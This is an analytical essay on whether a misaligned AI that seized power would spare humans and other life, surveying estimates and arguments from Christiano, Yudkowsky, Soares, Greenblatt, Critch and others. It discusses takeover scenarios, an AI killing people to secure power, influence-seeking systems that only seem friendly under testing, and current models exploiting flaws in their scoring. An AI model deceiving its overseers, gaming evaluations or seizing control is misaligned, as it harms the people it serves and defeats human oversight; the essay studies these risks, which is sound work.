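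The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels producing 37 watts per square metre would supply about 74 kilowatts from that land. An AI that let a worker keep the land in exchange for labour would give up this power. By this rough calculation, the exchange would be worthwhile only if a machine needed more than 74 kilowatts to do the same job.

The AI could also feed people more efficiently. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If factories could turn electricity into food at 10 per cent efficiency, feeding each person would take only about 1 kilowatt.

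| Power a machine needs to do one person's work | If people eat crops from fields | If people eat factory-made food |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilowatts | Keep the worker | Keep the worker |
| 10 kilowatts | Replace the worker | Keep the worker |
| 0.5 kilowatts | Replace the worker | Replace the worker |

These figures ignore housing, the energy needed to build the machines, and anyone who can't work. They suggest that people's usefulness to the AI would protect them best soon after a takeover, while capable robots were still scarce. Once machines could build more machines, labour would become cheap, and land and energy would be the scarce resources.

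In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have almost no problems that people could help it solve. They note that a human and a chess program working together now play worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted varied opinions, it could design a range of other AIs to provide them. A person might still do some job more cheaply than a machine for a long time, but this would protect everyone only if it were true of billions of people.

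Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing people own. He suggests that people could bribe it to do less damage, and that the worse the damage was, the more reason they would have to find a way to bribe it. But they would have to offer something the AI wanted, and a sufficiently powerful AI could usually take that without keeping its side of the bargain.

### How much would the AI have to care?

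An AI could keep people alive at a loss to itself if it cared about them enough. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimates that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, respecting gods whom most people think don't exist, and avoiding harm to strangers they hardly care about. Christiano suspects that most minds have messy preferences, so it would be hard to be confident that an AI had no concern at all for the civilisation that created it. He could accept a 50 per cent probability that it would care a little, but not one as low as 10 per cent.

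Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight only if it wanted something that depended on that sunlight, however small the sacrifice. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to do so. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible things to buy.

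This defeats the argument that people would be safe simply because the Solar System is large. It doesn't refute the view of Christiano, who agrees that an AI would need some motive to spare people but thinks it may well have one. Both sides agree that a completely indifferent AI with total power would probably kill everyone. They disagree about how likely a misaligned AI is to care slightly about people, and whether that kind of care would keep them alive.

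Soares thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work, so a very different mind would probably develop something people wouldn't recognise as kindness. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers could deliberately give an AI a precise concern for people, but it is less useful for estimating how often some concern would arise by accident from training on human writing and human approval.

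Soares told Christiano that an AI might well end up, by accident, caring a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but that it might then replace living people with an improved imitation. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky compare this to conservation. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power, they might remove the parasites that cause animals agony. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might alter people in a similar way. It might also decide that nearly all living things count equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

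Christiano thinks an AI's preferences would be messy, which makes it more likely that the AI would have some concern for people, but also more likely that it would have odd plans for them. He accepts that an AI might particularly want to turn Earth into a data centre, or might dislike humans. His estimate is more plausible than Soares's if the AI learns a widespread human norm, such as not killing people for their property, because that norm concerns people as they are. There is some evidence for this in current models, many of which follow rules even when breaking them would benefit them. But nobody knows whether such a norm would survive as a system became far more capable.

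### A share of its resources, or a fixed price?

An AI could have "a tiny preference" for sparing humans in two senses. It might be willing to devote a fixed share of its resources to them, such as a billionth, however much it acquired. Or it might give their lives a fixed value and compare that with what it could do with the resources instead. If sparing humans took a small percentage of the AI's resources, that would be reassuring only in the first case.

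A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives an example of the second kind, an AI that loses 1 point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use as it likes. Killing all 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid doing so. By Ord's figures, about 9,500 stars pass out of reach every second, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy. The AI would therefore accept a delay of only about 14 minutes to save everyone.

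An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources would accept a delay of about five years, since each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion. If keeping people alive takes a month, this AI would spare them, while an AI unwilling to accept a month's delay would kill them, though both could truthfully claim to care a little. Either AI would be safer if it valued extra stars less as it acquired more, or if it could save people without delaying its launches into space.

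A third possibility is that the AI refuses to kill people for gain, and so doesn't weigh their lives against the stars it could acquire. This would be the safest kind of concern for humans as long as it lasted, because no gain would be large enough to make the AI start killing.

### Would anyone else pay the AI to spare us?

An AI might keep people alive, or at least store scans of their brains, in the hope of selling them to friendly aliens it meets later. A stranger proposal is acausal trade, in which two agents who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that any civilisation that succeeds in aligning its AI should run realistic simulations of less fortunate ones, and give 10 real planets to each simulated AI that spares its humans. An AI that took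 over our world couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation. If it valued planets equally and had to give up one planet to spare Earth, the offer would be worth taking if the chance of being in a simulation was above one in eleven. Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, doubts that simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than something else. He has also argued, according to Matolcsi, that successful civilisations may be too rare to offer much, and that they might prefer to use their resources for other things. Matolcsi answers that some people, including him, would gladly give up resources to save others like them. Sparing Earth may require a larger sacrifice than he assumes, though, because a patient AI would lose about a quarter of a galaxy from a month's delay. Soares accepts that aliens might buy stored human minds, but everyone would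 have died first, and their revival would depend on the aliens' compassion.

### Could the AI have other reasons to kill?

An AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, the danger Soares raised. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching all of them closely enough to prevent a rival.

An AI's motive to kill humans pre-emptively depends on how powerful it has become. If it assigned each person a guard that used 1 kilowatt, guarding 8 billion people would take 8 trillion watts, or more than 40 per cent of all the energy humanity uses today. That might be a heavy burden for an AI that had just taken over, but an AI with a finished Dyson swarm would need less than one part in 40 trillion of its power. The AI could also limit the danger by taking control of chip factories and data centres, which are much easier to watch than people. Pre-emption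 is therefore a serious motive for a weak AI but a poor explanation of why a mature superintelligence would kill everyone. However, the AI would be weak first, and it could kill everyone before it became strong enough to guard them easily.

Christiano thinks a war between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The side that builds faster may get almost everything, so either side risks losing if it slows down for people's sake. Soares expects one AI to gain such a large lead that no long war takes place.

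Rivalry between AIs helps people in Thompson's argument but harms them in Christiano's. In Thompson's, AIs compete for people's output, so people can leave a ruler who takes too much. In Christiano's, AIs compete to build faster and damage people's habitat as they do so. Which is more realistic depends mainly on whether the AIs still need human workers. People could bargain with their labor if AIs needed it, but otherwise they would have nothing to offer a rival AI in return for protection.

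*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that people would fight back if an AI's industry began to make Earth uninhabitable. Either they would stop the AI early, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin therefore doubts that an AI would kill billions by accident and leave the rest alone. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths while they function, but deaths can rise very suddenly once they fail.

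This is a good reason to expect either few deaths or a great many, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because an AI that had destroyed every army and power grid would have much less to fear from the survivors. Levin also doubts that a misaligned AI would calculate what it would lose by sparing people. When current models defy humans, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona. The earlier experiments partly support this, since some models overstepped because they were confused. A future AI that acted this way might kill people even when doing so harmed its own interests.

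Training could also give an AI preferences about people. Its training data is full of humans, and people judge many of its outputs, so it might come to value a distorted version of human approval. It could then alter everyone's brains to make them approve of it. Their bodies might survive, but few people would consider them spared.

### From takeover to extinction

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, combines these possibilities into one estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, and defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts copying someone's brain into a computer as a death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection.

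Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone would compensate it for doing so. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be impatient, for instance, or caught up in an industrial race with others. It might also never act on such a minor preference, since people and organisations rarely do a good job of things they care very little about. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives a 68 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough, which he rounds to 70.

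He then adjusts for two possibilities. He gives a 30 per cent chance that the AI would have a much stronger motive to spare humans, enough to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it, which lowers the 20 per cent to about 15. He also allows that some AIs might not want to expand quickly. With both adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people at about 25 per cent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 per cent.

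| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| Killing people in order to seize or keep power | 5% |
| Total, rounded | 25% |

In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. That adds roughly another 25 percentage points, bringing the expected death toll to about half of all people. This figure is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half will survive.

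The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. The commenter who imagined an AI trading lives for stars put the chance of an AI having any motive to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. They thought it very unlikely that training would fail badly enough to allow a takeover but still produce genuine concern for living people.

A simplified version of Greenblatt's calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that everyone dies if the AI has no motive to spare them, which fits his figure of 15 per cent for extinction through industrial expansion. If the AI does have a motive, there is still a 4 per cent chance that it wants to kill people. If it doesn't want to, there is a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone anyway to secure its power. The chance of survival is then the chance of a motive multiplied by 0.96 and by 0.95. The last column keeps his figure of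 35 per cent for deaths when humanity survives.

| Assumptions | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% chance of a motive to spare people | 22% | 50% |
| 50% chance of a motive | 54% | 70% |
| 15% chance of a motive | 86% | 91% |
| 85% chance of a motive, but a 50% chance that the AI kills everyone to secure its power | 59% | 73% |

The first row gives 22 per cent instead of 25 because Greenblatt adds and rounds his figures. The second row uses the lowest probability of concern that Christiano found reasonable. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with the sceptic's 15 raises the chance of extinction almost fourfold. The last row shows that a small motive to spare people offers little protection if killing them makes a takeover much safer, and Greenblatt agrees.

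Levin reaches a similarly grim result for different reasons. Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Levin calculates that about 89 per cent of people would die in a takeover. If the 63 per cent are the cases without a takeover, the chance of extinction or near-extinction after one is 29 divided by 37, or about 78 per cent.

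Yudkowsky and Soares are even more confident. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they accept that people might survive but call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. They compare their warning to telling a friend not to drink poison because it will kill them, even though a doctor might just save them.

Nobody has observed an AI with the power to kill everyone, so none of these estimates is based on a measurement of how often misaligned AIs care about people. If an AI is completely indifferent to people and no longer needs their labour, it follows easily that it has no reason to spare anyone. If it cares about them slightly, the outcome depends on what form that concern takes and on whether killing people would help it win.

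An AI that cared enough about humans to keep them alive might still destroy the world they live in. Greenblatt estimates that leaving Earth's environment intact would take more resources than keeping people alive, though probably still less than a billionth of the total. An AI with only a very weak motive to spare people might therefore move everyone into shelters and then boil the oceans. Those people would count as survivors in his estimate.

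## Would all sentient life end, or only human life?

The sixth premise is that an expansionist AI would kill every sentient being within its reach, not only humans. This would be false if the AI killed every human but left whales alive, or if it killed the whales but sheltered some humans. It would also be false if the machines that replaced humans and animals could feel.

### Would nature outlive people?

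An expansionist AI would remain after humans died out, and would keep taking the sunlight, land and minerals that plants and animals need. Nature would have a better chance of recovering from a disaster that ends, such as a plague, which stops when it has nobody left to infect, or a nuclear war, after which the smoke from burning cities clears within years. Forests could then grow over the cities, and new species could evolve.

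Humans have already wiped out many species without malice, because they wanted the habitat. Nearly 90 per cent of plant growth on land and 80 per cent of the world's tree cover are now under direct human influence. But humans still need soil, pollinators and breathable air, so they have a reason to preserve some other life. An AI with its own factories and power stations would need none of these. It could also use most of the planet as raw material instead of leaving it in place beneath the surface, where about 12 million tonnes of rock and metal lie under each square metre.

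This argument is about what would happen after an AI killed all humans, so someone who expects an AI to spare people can still accept it. One defender puts the chance of nature surviving human extinction by AI below 0.1 per cent. A critic put it at about 1 per cent, but at tens of per cent if the AI instead kills most people and keeps a few. An AI that keeps a few people probably cares about something besides expansion, and that might help animals too.

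Whether animals would survive also depends on how the people died. If industrial expansion killed them, which is the largest part of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate, the same heat and darkness would kill animals. If the AI killed people only to seize or keep power, animals would die only if it went on to expand.

### Possible survivors

The first AI able to take over the world might be only a little cleverer than the best scientists, though much faster. It might kill people in self-defence but leave whales and other animals alone. If its goal were unbounded, however, its expansion would eventually kill them too. If its industry ran on nuclear power, and its energy use started at a thousandth of humanity's present level and doubled every year, its waste heat could within about 19 years reach a level that might collapse biodiversity.

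An AI might value nature but not people, since conservation is a common theme in human writing and may be a fairly simple goal for a machine to learn. But an AI that learned to value wild animals would probably learn to value people as well. The most likely exception is an AI that couldn't defeat humanity without killing everyone but could still spare the animals. Another is an AI that someone deliberately directed against humanity. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group, has called for exterminating humans for the sake of other species.

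The opposite result, in which people survive and the biosphere doesn't, may be more likely. Some things that might protect people wouldn't protect animals. An AI might spare people because their labour is useful, but most animals can't do work that would be useful to it. An AI might also learn the common human rule against killing people for their property, but most human societies allow people to kill animals for food and clear forests for farmland. An AI that followed human norms could do the same on a larger scale. But surviving people who controlled even a tiny share of the AI's resources could use that share to keep some animals alive.

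The biosphere could therefore be in more danger than humanity. Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at 25 per cent. If the biosphere dies in nearly all of those cases, and in a third of the cases where people survive (a proportion chosen only for illustration), its chance of dying after a takeover is about 50 per cent.

Microbes are the hardest living things to eliminate, but they probably feel nothing, so their survival would not preserve sentience. When bacteria began releasing oxygen more than two billion years ago, the gas was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth, yet organisms that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts. Bacterial spores can survive long exposure to vacuum and radiation, so an AI that did not sterilise its probes might carry some to other stars. The AI's machines might also run out of scarce elements before using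 most of the planet, which is largely iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium. That could save bacteria deep in the rock, but it would not save a forest on land that the AI used for solar panels.

### A society with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society with technology far beyond ours and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no beings that are conscious or whose welfare matters. He compared it to a Disneyland without children.

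A society of intelligent beings that feel nothing might arise without a takeover. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, described futures in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. Competition would not preserve the capacity to feel if it gave workers no advantage. Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy might be a globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of intelligent life succeed.

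Whether an AI's expansion would lead to this kind of empty society depends on whether machines can be conscious. A being is conscious if it has subjective experiences, and sentient if some of those experiences are good or bad for it.

### Can machines feel?

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. People tend to assume that intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in humans, and fluent language strengthens the impression. As far as Seth knows, nobody has called AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, conscious, although it works rather like a chatbot inside.

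Seth mainly argues against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. A program does the same computation on any suitable computer, even if a million years pass between steps. Seth argues that nobody can cleanly separate a brain's activity from its living material, and that experience, unlike a program, flows continuously in time. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so an exact silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. This is a problem for a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain with silicon, one neuron at a time, and the person notices no difference. The example doesn't establish that clearing waste has anything to do with feeling.

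In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth defends the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Fleming (2026) describes a reply he wrote with Nick Shea. They think only experiments can determine which mental functions need biological detail. Fleming finds it arbitrary to single out consciousness, since imagination or planning might need that detail just as much. He adds that engineers might one day reproduce the relevant biology in silicon.

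*The state of AI consciousness research*, a survey of experiments that assumes functionalism, makes the case for taking machine consciousness seriously. One approach checks an AI against a list of 14 properties that leading theories associate with consciousness. The researchers who developed the list concluded in 2023, and again in 2026, that no current AI was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that engineers could probably build one with many of the properties using existing techniques. In later work, AI models scored anonymised descriptions of animals and machines against six theories, and a coding agent scored only slightly below fish and bees. The score estimates whether a system has the properties in the theories, so it means little if the theories are wrong.

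Researchers have also studied behaviour by giving language models a game to win and describing some of the options as painful. The models gave up points to avoid those options, and gave up more when the pain was described as more intense. Biologists use similar trade-offs as evidence that animals feel pain, but language models have been trained on many descriptions of people avoiding pain and could be imitating them. Another team found that an open model claimed to have experiences in 96 per cent of its answers when the team suppressed its internal features for deception, and in 16 per cent when the team amplified those features. The claims are therefore unlikely to be simple lies, but the model could still have learned to make them from human writing.

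Most experts doubt that present AI systems are conscious. In a 2020 survey reported in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), about 3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82 per cent rejected or leaned against it. AI researchers gave a median probability of 1 per cent that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a model that combines evidence from many indicators. The model's starting probability that the language models of 2024 were conscious was about 17 per cent, and the evidence lowered it to about 8 per cent.

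The dispute has also reached the public. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* recounts that the biologist Richard Dawkins declared Claude conscious after talking with it for three days, and that Seth and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) attributes to McClelland the more cautious view that both camps claim too much. Nearly everything people know about consciousness comes from living organisms, and nobody knows how far it applies to anything else.

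The sixth premise, read strictly, requires that no part of the AI's industry feels anything, including the planner, its millions of assistants and any minds it simulates. Even if Seth is right about silicon, an AI might build machines based partly on living tissue, as Cotra thinks a superintelligence could. If any of these systems could feel, the AI would have replaced the sentient life on Earth without ending sentience.

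### Minds that suffer

Sentient machines would not necessarily make the outcome better. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could benefit enormously from small amounts of resources, and that failing to respect their interests could be a moral catastrophe. An AI indifferent to those interests would create minds that enjoyed their work or minds that hated it, whichever did the work better. Some people consider a universe full of suffering worse than one with no sentient life.

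Training by reward and punishment is one possible source of suffering. In *The state of AI consciousness research*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained language models in a meaningless maze and found an internal signal that tracked how well a model was doing. When they pushed this signal toward doing badly during unrelated tasks, the models' responses became gloomier and less confident, and the models repeatedly rechecked their mathematics. Nobody knows whether the models felt anything, but the result suggests that even simple training can draw on a general representation of things going well or badly.

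Simulations could involve far more minds. An AI that expected to meet or bargain with others might replay evolution to learn what kinds of intelligence it tends to produce. A rough calculation gives the scale:

- Perhaps 10^25 animal neurons exist on Earth at any moment. Over 500 million years, or 1.6 × 10^16 seconds, that makes 1.6 × 10^41 neuron-seconds.
- A detailed simulation of one neuron takes about 10^7 operations per second, so the whole history takes 1.6 × 10^48 operations.
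- A Dyson swarm that performed 10^42 operations per second would finish in about 19 days.

Running a million replays to separate regular patterns from luck would take about 50,000 years. If simulated animals can suffer, their suffering would vastly exceed that of all the animals in Earth's history. But an AI interested only in the final civilisations could simulate a few thousand minds in detail and fill in the rest with statistics. If Seth is right, animals simulated on ordinary computers would feel nothing, so there would be less reason to hope that machines would carry on sentience or to fear that they would suffer.

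### How bad would extinction be?

Nearly everyone agrees that an AI killing eight billion people would be terrible. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would also be bad, and they take three main positions.

Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out. On these views, if an AI killed everyone violently, all the harm would lie in the suffering and the lost years of life. If everyone freely chose not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, humanity's end would not be bad. A painless, instant death for everyone is a harder case, because how bad it is depends on whether death can harm someone who never experiences it. People who hold these views can still regard extinction by AI as the worst catastrophe possible. Those who knew that everyone was about to die might also suffer in ways that the victims of ordinary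 disasters don't, since they couldn't hope that their children or their work would outlast them.

Further-loss views also count the value of everything that would no longer happen. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99 per cent of people dying and everyone dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if about 5 billion people were alive at any time for another 10 million years, each living for 100 years, some 500 trillion people would have lives still to come. Other philosophers point to the loss of art, science and friendship, or of the only beings known to act for moral reasons. An expansionist AI would make these losses more permanent than a plague would, because it would leave no habitat in which another intelligent species could evolve.

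Pro-extinctionists believe the world would be better without people. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. Most pro-extinctionists, including Benatar, reject killing and hope that humanity will stop having children.

| View | An AI kills everyone, and nothing afterwards can feel | Everyone freely chooses to have no children |
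|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the deaths and suffering | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Even worse, because the future is lost too | Very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but the emptiness afterwards is better than continued human life | Better than continued human life |

Philosophers framed these positions around humans, but this scenario would also kill every other animal. Some environmentalists would welcome a world without people because forests and wildlife could recover, but they would have no reason to welcome a scenario that destroys those too. Other people think most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, because most starve or are eaten within days of birth. On that view, the end of all animal life might be an improvement. But researchers have too little evidence to say whether most wild animals' lives are bad on the whole, and an AI that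 ended animal suffering could create more suffering in its machines.

### Could a machine be a worthy successor?

Some thinkers would not count the replacement of humans by machines as a disaster. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have presented intelligent machines as humanity's natural heirs. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, value the growth of intelligence in itself, whether or not it is human. Under some definitions, the replacement might not even count as extinction. Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include an AI that had killed every human.

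This view is most plausible when the change is gradual and voluntary. If people slowly altered their bodies and minds over thousands of years until their descendants were machines, nobody would have to be killed in the process. In the extinction scenario, the AI kills the people it replaces, and many people who could accept artificial descendants would not accept murderers as worthy ones.

A successor would also need to have something good in its life, and intelligence doesn't guarantee that. Effective accelerationists have replied that conscious intelligence would outcompete unconscious intelligence in evolution, but they have given little argument for this, and Bostrom feared the opposite. Yudkowsky doesn't require that the future belong to biological humans either, but he expects an AI that wiped out humanity to want neither other happy minds nor happiness for itself. An AI that cared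 about curiosity and varied experience might be a better successor, but training could fail to instill these specific goals as easily as it could fail to instill kindness.

Replacement is also irreversible. People who keep control of the future can still choose to hand it over to machines later, once they know much more about machine minds. If an AI has already killed everyone and turns out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

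## How does this differ from other accounts of extinction by AI?

In other accounts of how AI could wipe out humanity, people die because companies compete, armies fight or somebody misuses an obedient machine. None of these accounts depends on an expansionist AI with a goal it can never satisfy.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts these accounts by who, if anyone, intended the killing. It defines omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans. An omnicide is either unintentional or intended by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. If an event fits several of these categories, it goes in the one listed first. A plan to kill some people that ends up killing nearly everyone counts as intentional, much as the law can treat bystanders' deaths in a planned murder as murder.

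The expansionist scenario doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the same AI with the same goal could cause omnicide unintentionally or on purpose, depending on how strong it was at the time. If it covers the farmland with solar panels and people starve, the omnicide is unintentional. If it first kills everyone who might build a rival, the omnicide is intended by the AI. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover would be split between the two categories, with 15 percentage points for industrial expansion and 9 for killing on purpose.

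Critch and Tsimerman's own example of omnicide intended by AI is also hard to classify. Two AI systems win a world war with the help of human allies and keep the survivors entertained while building an economy that runs without people. They then harvest the biosphere, including the humans, as fuel and building material for a new generation of carbon-based machines. This is close to the expansionist scenario, but an AI can use people as material without aiming to kill them, just as a logger can cut down a tree without aiming to kill the insects in it. Whether the deaths are intentional depends on whether foreseeing them counts as intending them.

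### An economy that stops feeding people

In Critch and Tsimerman's example of unintentional omnicide, no single AI is in charge. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many countries give them legal rights. In 2030 the robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon outnumber humans as customers and voters. Landowners in one region after another find that solar panels and machine infrastructure pay better than crops. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and most starve within a few years of the end of farming.

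A rough calculation shows why landowners might switch from crops to solar panels. Panels on one person's share of the world's cropland could supply 74 kilowatts, which would sell for about $32,000 a year at an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A crop of grain on the same land would sell for a few hundred dollars. Even if panels and upkeep took half the electricity income, grain could not compete. Farms survive today because people need only a small fraction of that much electricity, and the price would collapse if every farmer sold it, whereas a machine economy that kept growing would keep buying more.

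However, people with even a little money would not have to starve. If factories can make a person's food with 1 kilowatt, as assumed earlier, the electricity would cost about $440 a year at the same price. Everyone dies only if people have lost nearly all their income and property and can't vote for a food ration. The story therefore depends more on how people lose their money and votes than on the price of land.

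*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier version of the idea by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it a "production web". In this scenario, companies automate to work faster, and prefer to deal with other automated companies because those respond faster too. Eventually the companies supply one another with everything they need and have no commercial reason to protect people.

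### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose their influence even if only humans could vote. Governments and markets serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy, and because neither can run without human work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. When they wrote, pay for work had made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century. If machines do the work instead, most of that money stops going to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

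The best evidence for this comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people, and tend to rely less on ordinary people's consent. Even the harshest governments have so far needed human police, who can refuse an order or join a revolt, and automated police would remove that limit.

Obvious remedies could make matters worse. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people will depend for their living on a state that no longer needs anything from them.

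Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of disempowerment. In the milder form, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe form, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can't meet their basic needs. Only the severe form threatens everyone's life, and Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the process "could plausibly lead to human extinction". Neither form requires a misaligned AI, because each system can do exactly what its owner asks while society as a whole stops serving people.

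Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster with no meaningful opposition. They include plenty of feedback that speeds the decline but none that slows it. People also act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and people who expect to lose their livelihoods to AI may organise against it well before that happens.

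Kulveit and colleagues partly answer Jedlička's objection. A country that holds back AI risks falling behind those that don't, and companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics. These pressures could defeat some resistance, but that doesn't show resistance would fail everywhere. Jedlička's objection makes a quiet decline less likely, but the future still wouldn't be safe, because Jedlička expects serious social conflict instead.

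Jedlička also describes a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society is too weak to withstand the next shock. Society collapses in this account, whereas a disempowered society could keep running smoothly.

### Systems that pursue the wrong measure

Four years before his exchange with Soares, Christiano gave a two-part account of how people might lose control to many AI systems at once (*What failure looks like*, 2019).

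The first part concerns goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning can quickly find ways to reduce the number of reported crimes, but it is much harder to train a system to prevent crime, which is harder to measure directly. A police system that aims for fewer reports may suppress complaints. Similarly, advisers might persuade investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't. People would correct these failures for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to correct, and people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

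In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence. These would score well in training, because doing well gets a system used more widely. Testing for friendliness might only teach them to seem friendly. They would behave until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack left people unable to recover from many failures at once. A few systems would then stop cooperating, which would put others in unfamiliar conditions and make them fail too. The systems left in control would be too sophisticated for people to remove.

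Current models provide some evidence for parts of this account. They exploit flaws in how they are scored, and Vaid's experiments show that cheating can spread from one agent to another, though a warning can limit it. Christiano worries about systems that can outwit whoever is checking them, which those experiments didn't test.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a loss of control and says little about how anyone dies. A commenter complained that such wording leads readers to think the scenario involves no robot armies. By that stage, the commenter argued, any effective army would consist of robots, so humanity couldn't fight back even if it were united.

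Christiano's influence-seekers resemble an expansionist AI more closely than the AIs in other accounts do. They could spread through an economy for the same reason that expansionist AIs could fill a galaxy. But there would be many influence-seekers, perhaps with very different goals, and some might be satisfied with far less than a planet.

### War between automated armies

Two states could also destroy humanity with armies that follow orders. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, automation makes countries less dependent on trade, so they have less to lose by fighting. They defend their borders with millions of drones, and leaders who want to look tough programme the drones to strike back automatically if anyone crosses a line. Each counterattack crosses another line and triggers a larger counterattack. The leaders find it hard to back down without looking weak, and the drones keep fighting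 while people die.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons such a war might start. Automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. States can count one another's missiles but can't measure one another's AI capabilities, so both sides may expect to win. If a state fears that an enemy's AI will soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it may strike while they still work. It might do so even if the fear were mistaken, and some analysts think countermeasures would defeat any such AI. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent for giving machines a role in nuclear launches, an arrangement that might appeal to a weak state that was losing ground.

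*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated crisis games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure, although some reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models but 75 per cent of those with a deadline, so a test without a deadline could have made it look much less dangerous. The models may have been more aggressive than they would be as advisers, because they were playing a contest that somebody could win.

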